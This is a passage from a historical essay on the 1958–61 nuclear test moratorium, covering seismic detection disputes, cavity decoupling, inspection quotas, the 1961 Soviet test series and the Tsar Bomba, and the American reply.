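Burr and Montford call the American correction erroneous because the Air Force office that tracked foreign tests had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Richards and Zavales trace the estimate to records from just two years, 1932 and 1936. By 1962, better data had cut the estimated yearly number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 to about 40, and the number above magnitude 4 from 600 to 170. Soviet scientists had challenged the figures from the start, and some Air Force scientists also doubted them. The work was so classified that the error took years to come out.

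The Americans were partly right. First motion turned out to be a very unreliable way to identify explosions, because background noise often hides which way the ground first moved. In the early 1960s, too late to help the negotiators in Geneva, seismologists found a better method, which compares waves that travel along the Earth's surface with waves that travel through its interior. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion does. With this method, by the early 1970s, about zero earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China could be mistaken for a five-kiloton test.

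### The big hole

Early in 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the American research institute RAND, described a way to cheat. An ordinary underground explosion crushes the rock around it and sends a strong shock outward. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back instead of breaking, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could make the signal up to 300 times smaller. The Berkner panel thought a cheater could probably reduce the apparent yield only about tenfold.

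A formula that relates yield to magnitude shows how much this matters. Richards and Zavales give one, published in 1981, for explosions in wet volcanic rock at the Nevada Test Site:

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. For a five-kiloton explosion packed tightly in rock, log₁₀ 5 is about 0.70, so m is about 4.5. If a cavity makes the signal 300 times smaller, the magnitude falls by log₁₀ 300, or about 2.5, to 2.0. Romney thought at the time that the Geneva network could not reliably detect anything below magnitude 4 to 4.5.

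The United States later measured the effect with two nuclear explosions in a Mississippi salt dome. In October 1964 it fired Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device packed in the salt, which left a cavity about 34 meters across. In December 1966 it fired Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, inside that cavity. Sterling's signal was about 70 times smaller than a packed explosion of the same yield would have produced. For the five-kiloton example, the different estimates give:

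| Five-kiloton explosion | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| Packed in rock | 4.5 |
| In a cavity, apparent yield ten times smaller (Berkner panel) | 3.7 |
| In a cavity, signal 70 times smaller (as measured with Sterling) | 2.6 |
| In a cavity, signal 300 times smaller (Latter) | 2.0 |

So decoupling works, though less well than Latter had calculated, but the cavity is hard to dig. Robert Bacher, a Caltech physicist who reviewed the problem for the government in July 1959, estimated that a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic meters, at a cost of $2–4 million. A five-kiloton test would need half that volume, a sphere nearly 100 meters across. A country that cheated would also have to dispose of the excavated rock in secret. An American plan of 1962, which had no need for secrecy, allowed a year and $3.2 million for a cavity to hold an explosion of only 100 tons.

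Eisenhower nevertheless heard the most alarming account of decoupling. On 23 July 1959 his new science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that a country could in theory make a 100-kiloton test look like a virtually undetectable half-kiloton one. By Bacher's ratio, that would take a cavity about 270 meters across. Kistiakowsky also used the inflated earthquake figures. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

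Geology would have made cheating harder still. Explosions at the Soviet Union's later underground test site in East Kazakhstan produced stronger seismic signals than equal ones in Nevada. By the formula for that site, a packed five-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.0, and reducing its signal 70-fold still leaves about 3.1. Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network, which was never built, could have monitored the world down to magnitude 3. The comparison is rough, because a cheat might have chosen salt or softer rock elsewhere, but it suggests that even a decoupled five-kiloton test would have been risky.

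Latter and Bethe presented the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva in late 1959. Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned", since presenting it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. They asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to get around it. Treaty designers do have to think about how someone might break a treaty, though the complaint about tone was fair. Harold Brown, a physicist advising the American delegation, wrote that the Soviet scientists accepted the theory in private and denied it in public. The meeting ended in December with three separate national statements. When Eisenhower announced that month that the moratorium would expire, he blamed "politically guided Soviet experts".

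### Who would inspect, and how often?

The United States argued that inspection was necessary because the Soviet Union was a closed society, where the government could test in secret and pull ahead while the United States kept its word. Without visits, Moscow could claim that any deep underground explosion was an earthquake. Western experts also pointed out that someone at a Soviet-run station could tamper with the instruments, swapping a few wires to make an explosion's upward first movement look like a downward one. They wanted foreigners at the stations, while the Soviet Union wanted the host country to supply most of the staff.

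The Soviet Union objected that inspectors would be spies, and the Americans gave it some grounds for thinking so. Burr and Montford found that the hope of opening up Soviet society significantly influenced Washington's thinking about inspection, and Eisenhower spoke of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the country. Khrushchev also had something to hide, since he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Inspections could therefore have harmed the Soviet Union by exposing its weakness, even if it was keeping a test ban.

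At first the Soviet Union wanted an international commission to decide on each visit, with a veto for every nuclear power, so a country could have blocked an inspection of its own secret test. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the powers instead agree on a yearly number of visits and hold no vote on individual ones. He thought that "no large number would be necessary", because the possibility of a visit would deter cheating. The argument then shifted from the veto to the number of visits.

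| | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1958 | Visits to all suspicious unidentified events | A decision on each visit, with a veto |
| May 1959 | Technical criteria to decide | A fixed number without a vote, but not a large one |
| Spring 1960 | About 20 a year in the Soviet Union | Heads of government to settle the number |
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Mid-1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |

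American officials disagreed about how certain they needed to be of catching a violation. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles as secretary of state, was willing to accept an "imperfect" system and said that Eisenhower wanted only a reasonable level of deterrence. John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission, was worried by what he called a new concept. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a system that nobody could beat. Seismologists could estimate the chance of catching a violator, but whether that chance was high enough was a political question. Richards and Zavales think the talks suffered because governments kept asking technical experts to answer it.

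Much of the gap between the 20 visits Washington wanted and the three Moscow offered came from the faulty American earthquake count. Washington justified its figure first as 30 percent and then as 20 percent of the unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4.75. By August 1962, better data suggested that there would be only 10 to 15 such events a year, so the same percentages would have required between two and five visits. Nobody at Geneva knew this in 1960, and the Soviet offer had other drawbacks, including a demand that there be no inspections while the first posts were being built, which would probably take four years.

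### The near-agreement of 1960

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a ban that left out smaller underground tests, the hardest to check. It would cover tests in the atmosphere and under water, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, then thought to correspond to about 20 kilotons in Nevada. The three powers would do joint research to lower the threshold. On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold and the research, on condition that all three powers also observe a moratorium on the smaller underground tests.

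This was a larger Soviet concession than either side realized. Magnitude 4.75 later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only about 2.5 kilotons at the Soviet site in East Kazakhstan, so the treaty would have restricted Soviet underground testing more tightly than American testing. An early hint of this came on 3 March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported a signal as strong as that of a five-kiloton nuclear explosion under Rainier conditions. Because the report lacked supporting details, Latter did not accept it, but Richards and Zavales find it about right.

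McCone and the Defense Department opposed any moratorium without controls. Eisenhower overruled them and agreed to a one-year moratorium, leaving his successor to decide whether to continue it. The number of inspections and the length of the moratorium remained unsettled, and the leaders planned to discuss both at a summit in Paris in May.

On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. The crisis wrecked the summit. It also made the Soviet complaint about espionage harder to dismiss, since the United States had been secretly photographing the territory it was asking to access.

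In Burr and Montford's account, the U-2 incident ended the chance of a treaty that spring. It certainly wrecked the Paris meeting at which Khrushchev had said he would discuss the number of visits. It is impossible to know whether he would have accepted more than three there, because he named that figure only in July, when relations were already bad. In May the negotiators were also still arguing about the network of posts. The United States wanted 21 in the Soviet Union, and Moscow offered 15.

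In March 1961 the Soviet delegation hardened its position by demanding that a three-member council, representing the West, the Soviet bloc and the neutral countries, run the control organization in place of a single administrator. The council's members would have to act unanimously, which brought back the veto in another form. A month later John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, wrote that the Soviet negotiators evidently meant to avoid a prompt agreement, according to Foreign Relations of the United States.

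### When is an experiment a test?

None of these plans dealt with very small nuclear experiments like the ones Eisenhower had approved for January 1960. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gives the fullest account and describes a safety problem. A nuclear weapon contains high explosive, which compresses the fissionable material to set off the chain reaction. If an accident detonates the explosive at a single point, the weapon should produce no nuclear yield. In June 1959 two members of the laboratory's design group warned that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might not meet this standard. Four systems that had entered service in 1958 were in doubt.

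Before the halt, the laboratory would have settled the question with a nuclear test. It now proposed to fire weapons with most of the fissionable material removed, adding a little more each time until a chain reaction barely began. Eisenhower approved, with a limit of one pound of high explosive. The message of approval, dated 31 December 1959, said that this type of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

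Los Alamos ran 35 of these hydronuclear experiments between January 1960 and the end of the moratorium, most of them releasing far less energy than the limit allowed. The largest, in June 1961, released as much energy as four-tenths of a pound of explosive. The Livermore laboratory ran a smaller number in Nevada. According to Thorn and Westervelt, the experiments led to a safer version of one deployed weapon but could contribute almost nothing to the design of new ones. They also acknowledge that some of the experiments collected basic data on fissionable materials, and that the program preserved skills the laboratory needed when full testing resumed. On this evidence, safety was the main purpose, but the experiments also made it easier to end the halt.

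Whether the hydronuclear experiments counted as nuclear tests depended on the definition, and there was no official definition of a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt suggest drawing the line where fission releases at least as much energy as an equal weight of high explosive, which puts the experiments well below it. Scoville, by then a prominent opponent of testing, also said they were not bomb tests. The NRDC, an American environmental group, describes a hydronuclear test as a kind of nuclear weapons test, but notes that no definition is generally accepted. The experiments were physically very different from a bomb test, but other governments would have needed a lot of trust in a government that decided in secret what counted as a test.

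No monitoring network could have detected these experiments, because the largest released about one five-millionth of the energy of a one-kiloton explosion. A treaty could ban them, but other countries would have had to rely on spies or on a government's word to know whether they had stopped. American officials faced the same problem during the test ban talks of the late 1970s and decided they wanted to allow experiments with explosive yields of up to 100 pounds.

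### Did the Soviet Union test in secret?

American officials worried throughout the halt that the Soviet Union was testing underground, but they had no reliable way to find out. On 19 April 1961 Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told the National Security Council that he could give no assurance either way, and that it would be a "matter of luck" if the American system detected a small Soviet test. A month earlier, Fisk had estimated in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* that if three more years of research went as planned, the United States would have a 60 to 90 percent chance of detecting an underground explosion of one or two kilotons in the Soviet Union or China.

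Six days after Dulles spoke, the intelligence agencies completed SNIE 11-9-61, which formally estimated that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret. The agencies based this judgment on Soviet motives because the instruments could not settle the matter. They still did not rule out secret tests after the Soviet Union resumed testing. In a September estimate, the CIA (1961) wrote that if there had been secret tests, some of the new explosions would be designed to exploit their results.

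Scoville had made a similar judgment from watching the Soviet scientists in 1958. They had pressed for a network that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, which would have been odd if they planned to evade it. He predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a halt rather than risk being caught violating it, and Moscow did openly abandon the halt in 1961.

Current evidence supports him. Richards and Zavales date the first Soviet underground nuclear explosion to 11 October 1961, almost six weeks after the Soviet Union openly resumed testing. If they are right, the secret underground tests that American officials feared never took place. The October explosion had a magnitude of about 4.8, and six stations in a new American-run network and one in Sweden recorded it from abroad.

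## Why did the Soviet Union resume testing in 1961, and what did it gain?

Khrushchev had decided to resume testing by 10 July 1961, seven weeks before he announced it publicly. He gave different people different reasons, and good evidence supports two of them: Soviet designers had a backlog of weapons to test, and he wanted to look strong in the Berlin crisis. The tests produced a great deal of useful data, and for almost eight months the Soviet Union was the only one of the three powers testing in the atmosphere. The Soviet tests also set off the busiest period of nuclear testing up to then.

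### From the Kremlin to the first explosion

Soviet crews had been preparing the test sites for many months. American intelligence agencies called this work "contingent" in a secret paper, the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961), meaning that Moscow could have prepared the sites without having decided to use them, perhaps only to be able to answer an American test quickly.

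On 10 July Khrushchev summoned the scientists of Arzamas-16, the main Soviet weapons laboratory, to the Kremlin and told them that tests would start again in the fall. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was the only person at the meeting who openly disagreed. He argued that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. Khrushchev was furious and replied that he would be "a jellyfish and not Chairman of the Council of Ministers" if he listened to people like Sakharov, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021).

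Sakharov also had a moral objection to testing. In 1958 he had published a calculation that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere, even by a "clean" bomb, would cause 6,600 deaths over the next 8,000 years, because neutrons from the explosion make radioactive carbon. *Responsibility of the Scientist* (sakharov.space) quotes his memoirs, where he put the figure at 10,000. He nevertheless followed orders and managed the work on the largest bomb in the series. He hoped that if the designers got everything they wanted from these tests, nobody would ask for more atmospheric tests.

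The idea for that bomb came up at the same meeting. Khrushchev seems to have asked for proposals, and someone, possibly the designer Yuri Trutnev, suggested a 100-megaton weapon. Khrushchev seized on the idea. In August officers carried a wooden model of the bomb into another Kremlin meeting, and one of them remembered Khrushchev stroking the model for a long time.

In its announcement of 30 August, the Soviet Union claimed that the United States was about to start testing underground. It also boasted of designs for bombs of 20, 30, 50 and 100 megatons. The first explosion came on 1 September, 49 hours after the broadcast, according to TIME.

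The leaders of the non-aligned countries opened a conference in Belgrade the same day. The American agencies thought that Moscow expected the conference to condemn a resumption by either side and preferred to announce its tests first. They also thought the shock might frighten the neutral leaders into demanding East–West talks, and that this had partly happened at the conference. New Western proposals at Geneva in late August may also have hurried the announcement, because neutral governments would probably have welcomed them. These explanations are plausible, but the agencies were inferring Soviet motives from the timing of events.

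### Waiting for the Americans to go first

Khrushchev would have liked the United States to end the halt first. On 26 July, 16 days after the Kremlin meeting, he spent most of a day with McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. According to the Soviet notes, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1961), he said his scientists wanted test explosions for a 100-megaton bomb, and he had told them the Americans might test first "and thereby help us". He also recalled telling Kennedy in Vienna that if the United States began testing, the Soviet Union would follow.

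Khrushchev told McCloy he was under strong pressure to test and had resisted it so far. This was misleading, unless the July decision was less firm than it sounded. The accounts of the Kremlin meeting are participants' later recollections, which can't settle how firm it was. American agencies, which didn't know about the meeting, dated the decision to late July. But the designers had less than four months to build a bomb of a size nobody had tested, so they must have started work almost at once. Khrushchev had probably made up his mind and was keeping open the chance that Washington would spare him the blame.

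Some Americans had guessed that Khrushchev was hoping the United States would test first. In *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8*, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy (1961), passed on Kistiakowsky's view that the Russians were "champing at the bit" for an American test that would free them to hold their own. Bundy also reported that nobody saw much advantage in American tests before the end of the year.

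The American plan was slower than Moscow claimed. Bundy (1961) recorded in *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* that Kennedy would send his negotiator, Arthur Dean, back to Geneva for "one last try" and then take the matter to the United Nations. Kennedy might quietly authorize standby preparations, for tests no earlier than 1962.

A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky had found no proposed test so urgent that a reasonable delay would be critical, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*. The Joint Chiefs wanted to resume testing promptly. At the National Security Council on 8 August, McCloy argued for waiting until 1962 because of the coming UN session. Kennedy said that the United States "should clearly resume testing fairly soon", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of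 Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*. After the meeting he allowed the laboratories to run small nuclear experiments with yields of up to a ton of TNT. The White House also asked the Atomic Energy Commission that day for a standby test plan, as the Office of the Historian's *August 1961* shows.

The Soviet government was wrong that American tests were imminent, but it correctly saw that the United States was moving toward resuming them. If Khrushchev had waited about six more months, Kennedy might well have resumed testing first and taken the blame. Khrushchev evidently thought that testing that fall was worth more than avoiding the blame.

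### Weapons and Berlin

The military case for testing had been building for years. The intelligence agencies listed missile defense as a reason to test, and thought it the most urgent, along with very powerful warheads, lighter ones and designs that used less fissionable material. Panofsky's panel concluded that the United States would keep its technological lead for some time if neither side tested. Soviet designers therefore had more reason than the Americans to want the halt to end, especially if they needed smaller warheads for mobile missiles. In Geneva that November, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Tsarapkin said the Soviet Union had resumed testing because the United States was ahead and could not be allowed to stay there.

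It is hard to tell whether the pressure to test came mainly from Khrushchev or from the scientists and the military. Khrushchev claimed in his memoirs that they had pressed him, which shifted the responsibility onto them. He told McCloy that discoveries had piled up and the designers wanted to try them out, but McCloy told the National Security Council that Khrushchev had described the military's pressure as strategic rather than technical. At the Kremlin meeting, Khrushchev announced the tests and Sakharov, a leading designer, opposed them. But the scientists at the laboratories were hardly reluctant. Sakharov had been thinking about a giant bomb before anyone formally asked for one, and his colleagues had worked out a scheme for it after reading speculation in the foreign press in 1960.

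Khrushchev wanted to test because of the backlog, and the Berlin crisis explains why he chose the summer of 1961. He was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end the Western powers' occupation rights in West Berlin, and they were refusing to give way. He also had few long-range missiles to back up the threat. Wellerstein calls the crisis the real instigator of the tests.

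The American agencies came to a similar view, but the sequence they described doesn't fit the dates. They thought Khrushchev had turned to testing after milder shows of strength (an air show, a halt to troop reductions and an increase in the defense budget) failed to move the West. He had announced the troop and budget measures on 8 July, and the air show took place the next day, so on 10 July he could not have known whether they had worked. The tests look like part of the same set of measures, planned together, which ties them to Berlin more closely than the agencies realized.

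Khrushchev's words support this. He told McCloy in July that Western threats over Berlin were strengthening those who wanted to test. That was partly a bargaining move, since it gave Kennedy a reason to be more accommodating. But Khrushchev still brought up Berlin after the tests began, when he no longer had that bargaining motive.

### What Khrushchev told Nehru

Khrushchev discussed the resumption on 7 September, the date of the American estimate, in a long talk with Nehru, who had come to Moscow after the Belgrade conference. According to the Soviet record, *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1961), Khrushchev complained that the United States had answered his proposals on Germany by mobilizing. He said clean air was no use to the Soviet people if the West was preparing to attack them. He also cited the French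 tests.

He also argued that the Soviet Union was entitled to parity because it had held fewer tests than the Western powers. It was well behind, but nothing from before September shows that he or his advisers based any decision on the count, and even after the tests of 1961 and 1962 the Soviet total was still about 80 below the Western total. Parity in the number of tests was probably a debating point, though parity in the weapons themselves was a serious aim.

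Khrushchev told Nehru that a test ban would be a "sleeping pill" for the public, because production of nuclear weapons would continue under it. He also again refused Western inspection. Moscow had been hardening its terms at Geneva since March, and if Khrushchev no longer expected or wanted a treaty, he had little to lose in the negotiations by ending the moratorium.

According to a handwritten note on the record, Khrushchev had not reviewed it, so nobody had edited it on his behalf. The record is good evidence of what he wanted Nehru, a sympathetic neutral leader, to hear, but weaker evidence of why he resumed testing. He was also not honest with Nehru about the tests themselves. He said that the largest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons and that an airplane could not drop a bomb that big and escape. Less than eight weeks later, a Soviet bomber escaped after dropping a 50-megaton bomb.

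The American estimate has a different weakness, which is that the analysts behind it had no access to Soviet deliberations. They admitted that they did not yet know what the tests were for, though they rightly expected a very powerful explosion soon, perhaps bigger than any previous Soviet test. They also suspected Chinese pressure against a test ban. Khrushchev had flatly denied to McCloy that there was any, and neither the suspicion nor the denial settles the question.

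### What the tests achieved

The Arms Control Association counts 59 Soviet tests between 1 September and early November 1961. In a televised address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy said there were more than 40, probably because the Americans had missed or left out some small explosions. He said 14 of the tests had yields of one megaton or more. Wellerstein mentions one of 12.5 megatons by mid-October, in addition to the 50-megaton test. Even if the other 12 were only a megaton each, the series came to about 75 megatons, and the true total was certainly higher.

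Two-thirds of that minimum came from one 60,000-pound bomb, later known as the Tsar Bomba. To save time, the designers used a casing left over from a giant bomb that an earlier team had abandoned in the 1950s. At full strength it would have yielded 100 megatons, but Sakharov had the uranium in its last stage replaced with lead. This halved the yield and removed most of the fallout, with only about 3 percent of the energy coming from fission. On 27 October the UN General Assembly appealed to Moscow not to test it. Three days later, the Soviet Union detonated the bomb over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

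It was a poor weapon. The distance at which a bomb does a given amount of blast damage grows only with the cube root of its yield:

r ∝ Y^(1/3)

Damage from a 100-megaton bomb reaches only about 2.15 times as far as damage from a 10-megaton bomb and covers about 4.6 times the area. Ten 10-megaton bombs could cover ten times the area for roughly the same total weight as the larger bomb. According to Time's *The Atom*, many American military thinkers took the test as a sign that the Soviet Union lacked the missiles to deliver smaller warheads in large numbers. Kennedy called the test a political act.

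In private, Kennedy's administration was less dismissive. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its laboratories what it would take to build an American version, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Kennedy on 18 October that one could be in the stockpile within six months to a year if given top priority. According to declassified papers Wellerstein found, a scientist at the Sandia laboratory said early in 1962 that the military would feel good with a few such bombs, even though no known target justified them.

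The less famous tests mattered more. Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that more than half the series went into developing new weapons. The 14 large explosions raised the Soviet total in that range from 16 to 30, while the United States had held 20 before the halt. This gave the Soviet Union a clear lead in tests of the warheads that its missiles could carry. It used other explosions, one of them more than 100 miles up, to measure the effects on radar and communications, which designers of missile defenses needed to know.

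Even so, Kennedy said that the series had not given the Soviet Union superiority. The concession is believable because he was arguing for new American tests and had reason to make the Soviet gains sound large. It also fits what his experts had written before the tests began. Panofsky's panel thought that if the Soviet Union tested secretly underground while the United States abstained, it could take the technological lead in as little as three to four years of extensive work. *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser on Disarmament* noted that one or even two new generations of weapons had appeared within three years. The two-month series was a good start on a new generation, and Kennedy expected Soviet laboratories to spend two or three years working through the results.

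The tests gained the Soviet Union nothing visible over Berlin. Western troops stayed in the city. Khrushchev announced the 50-megaton test in a speech on 17 October, and in the same speech he dropped his demand for a German peace treaty by the end of the year.

### The American reply

On 31 August Kennedy met the National Security Council and congressional leaders. The *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council* (American Presidency Project, 1961) called the Soviet announcement "a form of atomic blackmail". Adlai Stevenson, now ambassador to the United Nations, proposed in his *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations* (1961) that an international appeal to Moscow come first, and that the United States decide to test only after Moscow had rejected it. He pointed out that if the Soviet Union agreed to postpone its tests, the United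 States would have to do the same.

On 3 September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Khrushchev an immediate ban on tests in the atmosphere. They asked for no new inspection, since existing instruments could detect such tests, and gave him until 9 September to accept (Kennedy 1961, *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*). But on 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered underground tests. Explaining the decision to Macmillan that day, he wrote that the gravest danger was "that we may seem less determined than Khrushchev" (Kennedy 1961, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

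Two days later, Khrushchev complained to Nehru that Kennedy had not waited for an answer. On 9 September he called the offer a "dishonest deal". According to a declassified American chronology held by ICAAD, a human rights organization, he argued that a ban on atmospheric tests alone would let the West keep improving its weapons through underground tests, which the United States had already been preparing.

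He had a point, since only the United States had any experience of testing underground. Panofsky's panel had advised Kennedy that testing only underground would not seriously impair American weapons development. The offer would have protected the world from fallout, but it would also have stopped the Soviet series after a few days while leaving the United States free to begin its own. Khrushchev accepted a similar ban in 1963, after both sides had finished their atmospheric series.

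The first American underground test took place on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. The United States was less ready than this suggests. The chronology at ICAAD records that a request to buy cable at once was made on the day Kennedy gave his order, and its compiler found no sign that anyone had acted on the cable lists drawn up in July and August. Officials worried that the small tests available would look feeble beside the Soviet ones, until Seaborg persuaded Kennedy not to rush into anything larger. The White House then presented their lack of fallout as an advantage.

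Atmospheric tests took much longer. Kennedy ordered preparations on 2 November, and the first plan was to begin on 1 March, according to ICAAD's chronology. He wanted to use Christmas Island, a British territory in the Pacific, but Macmillan was in no hurry. Macmillan had made a proposal in October, which Bundy thought would stop the United States from testing without Macmillan's consent. Washington unanimously rejected it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1961). Macmillan eventually agreed to lend the island but wanted Kennedy to link the tests to a new disarmament initiative.

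Kennedy's advisers were also divided. Rusk thought the country's security depended on atmospheric tests. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, thought the tests would be useful but the country would be safe without them for the time being. Stevenson believed restraint would win over the non-aligned countries. On 2 March 1962 Kennedy announced that the tests would begin in late April unless the Soviet Union first signed a treaty with inspection. Khrushchev replied that American tests in the atmosphere would force him to resume his own, according to Papers Past's *Soviet Threat To Resume Tests*.

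The American series, Operation Dominic, opened on 25 April 1962, 236 days after the first Soviet explosion, and ran until 3 November. It included more than 30 explosions with a combined yield of about 40 megatons, less than the Tsar Bomba alone. The Soviet Union held another series the same year. By then testing had become self-perpetuating. Two rival Soviet laboratories had each built much the same warhead, and in September 1962 Sakharov tried to stop the second test because he thought it pointless. Officials moved it forward without telling him, and he wept at his desk.

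### Making up for lost time

Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers in the six years from 1953 to 1958, and more than 200 American and Soviet tests of all kinds in 1961 and 1962. Nearly all of the second group fell within 16 months. The Arms Control Association's yearly figures make the change of pace clearer:

| Period | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | Tests per month |
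|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 4.6 |
| January to early November 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 11.5 |
| Early November 1958 to August 1961 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| September to December 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 17 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 15 |

The three powers tested faster after the halt than in the rush just before it. They held 246 tests between September 1961 and the end of 1962. If they had continued at the 1957 rate of 55 a year, they would have held about 230 between November 1958 and the end of 1962. On that comparison, the halt delayed tests but did not reduce their number.

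The comparison may be unfair, because testing had been speeding up every year and might have continued to. The halt also kept three years of fallout out of the air. But it left laboratories with a backlog of untested designs and gave governments a reason to test them quickly.

### When does it pay to go first?

A small illustrative model helps show why an eight-month head start could be tempting when a two-week one would not be. The lengths of the two head starts come from 1961–62, and the other numbers are made up.

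Suppose a government is thinking of ending a halt. Let g be what it gains from each month in which it tests and its rival does not, and let L be its head start in months. Let v be what the halt is worth to it per month, and T the number of months it expects the halt to last if it does nothing. Resuming first pays when:

g × L > v × T

Take g = 3, v = 1 and T = 12. The Soviet head start in the atmosphere, L, was 236 days, or about eight months, so resuming gains 3 × 8 = 24 and loses 1 × 12 = 12. If the United States could have answered in the atmosphere as fast as it did underground, L would have been about half a month, and resuming would have gained only 1.5 while still losing 12. With these values, resuming is worthwhile only if the head start is longer than four months.

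T matters as much as L. A government that expects its rival to test soon loses little by testing first. With T = 5, the break-even head start falls to less than two months. McCloy had told Khrushchev that many people in the United States wanted to resume testing and that Washington could not tolerate the situation for long, so Khrushchev may have concluded that the halt was nearly over anyway. The value of the halt, v, was probably also lower for the Soviet Union than for the United States, since the halt preserved an American lead.

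The obvious remedy is for each side to stay ready, so that neither can expect much of a head start. But readiness also affects T, because a rival can't easily tell standby preparations from preparations to break the halt. Suppose that American readiness had cut the Soviet head start to two months:

| | Gain from resuming first (g × L) | Value of the halt (v × T) | Does resuming pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
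| Rival unprepared: L = 8, T = 12 | 24 | 12 | Yes |
| Rival ready: L = 2, T = 12 | 6 | 12 | No |
| Rival ready and looks about to test: L = 2, T = 5 | 6 | 5 | Yes |

In the last row, the preparations defeat their own purpose. Something similar happened in 1961, with plenty of alarm but less readiness. Soviet crews were preparing test sites while American officials were asking for standby plans. The Soviet government cited the American preparations both when it announced its tests and when it rejected the proposed ban on atmospheric testing.

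The model leaves out blame, which Khrushchev clearly cared about, since he hoped for an American test. Blame can be added as a penalty on the right-hand side, but it would have to exceed 12 to change the answer in the first row. It also falls unevenly on the two countries. The American agencies thought that neutral countries would press the United States for concessions even after a Soviet offense, because the United States was more susceptible to public opinion than the Soviet Union.

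The gains from testing are also less steady than a single g implies. The Soviet Union tested for only two of the eight months, then needed time to study the results. Khrushchev could not have known L when he decided to resume testing. He could guess that the Americans would need months to organize a series in the Pacific, but the arguments with Macmillan and among Kennedy's advisers lengthened his head start by more than he could reasonably have expected.

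### "Never to offer again"

American officials turned against informal testing halts well before Kennedy opposed them publicly. The Office of the Historian's *October 1961* records that Seaborg was already opposing a return to an uncontrolled moratorium that month. That fall, India asked the General Assembly to call for a ban on all tests, without inspection, and the administration answered that a treaty was the proper way to end testing. When the Geneva talks reopened in November, Rusk refused to promise that the United States would not test during them.

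In his address of 2 March 1962, Kennedy said the country had learned enough about secret preparations and the advantages of a long test series "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He said his government had studied whether the United States could accept another halt while keeping its own tests in constant readiness, and had found this impossible. Top scientists in a free society would not go on preparing an experiment that might never take place, he argued, and large laboratories could not stay alert while waiting for another country to break its word.

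The point about scientists matches what Bethe's panel had predicted in 1958. The demand for inspection fits the events less well. Inspectors would have looked for secret tests, but the Soviet Union had probably held none and had instead prepared in secret to resume testing. Even a treaty with every inspection that Washington wanted could have ended with two days' notice and a full series of tests. A treaty would have made breaking the halt more serious, which might have mattered to Khrushchev, but inspection alone would not have removed his head start.

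Kennedy's rule was also more flexible than it sounded. On 26 January 1963, during new talks with the Soviet Union and Britain, he postponed underground tests in Nevada. This halt involved no inspection, though it was short and he could end it whenever he liked. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) ruled out only another "indefinite moratorium" and said the United States was maintaining the capability and readiness to resume at any time.

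He could now promise readiness because the laboratories had been testing for more than a year and had work under way. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 let them keep testing underground, and the Joint Chiefs supported it on conditions that included continued testing. In case the treaty failed and atmospheric testing resumed, engineers at Sandia developed standard bomb casings that aircraft could use to drop experimental warheads at short notice. One casing was too big to fit inside a B-52 and would have hung half out of the bomb bay, as the Tsar Bomba had hung from its bomber.

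## How did the Soviet moratorium of 1985–87 run, and how did it end?

After 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept testing underground, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty allowed. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it when Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Within five months Gorbachev had stopped all Soviet testing. The halt lasted nearly 19 months, and the United States kept testing throughout.

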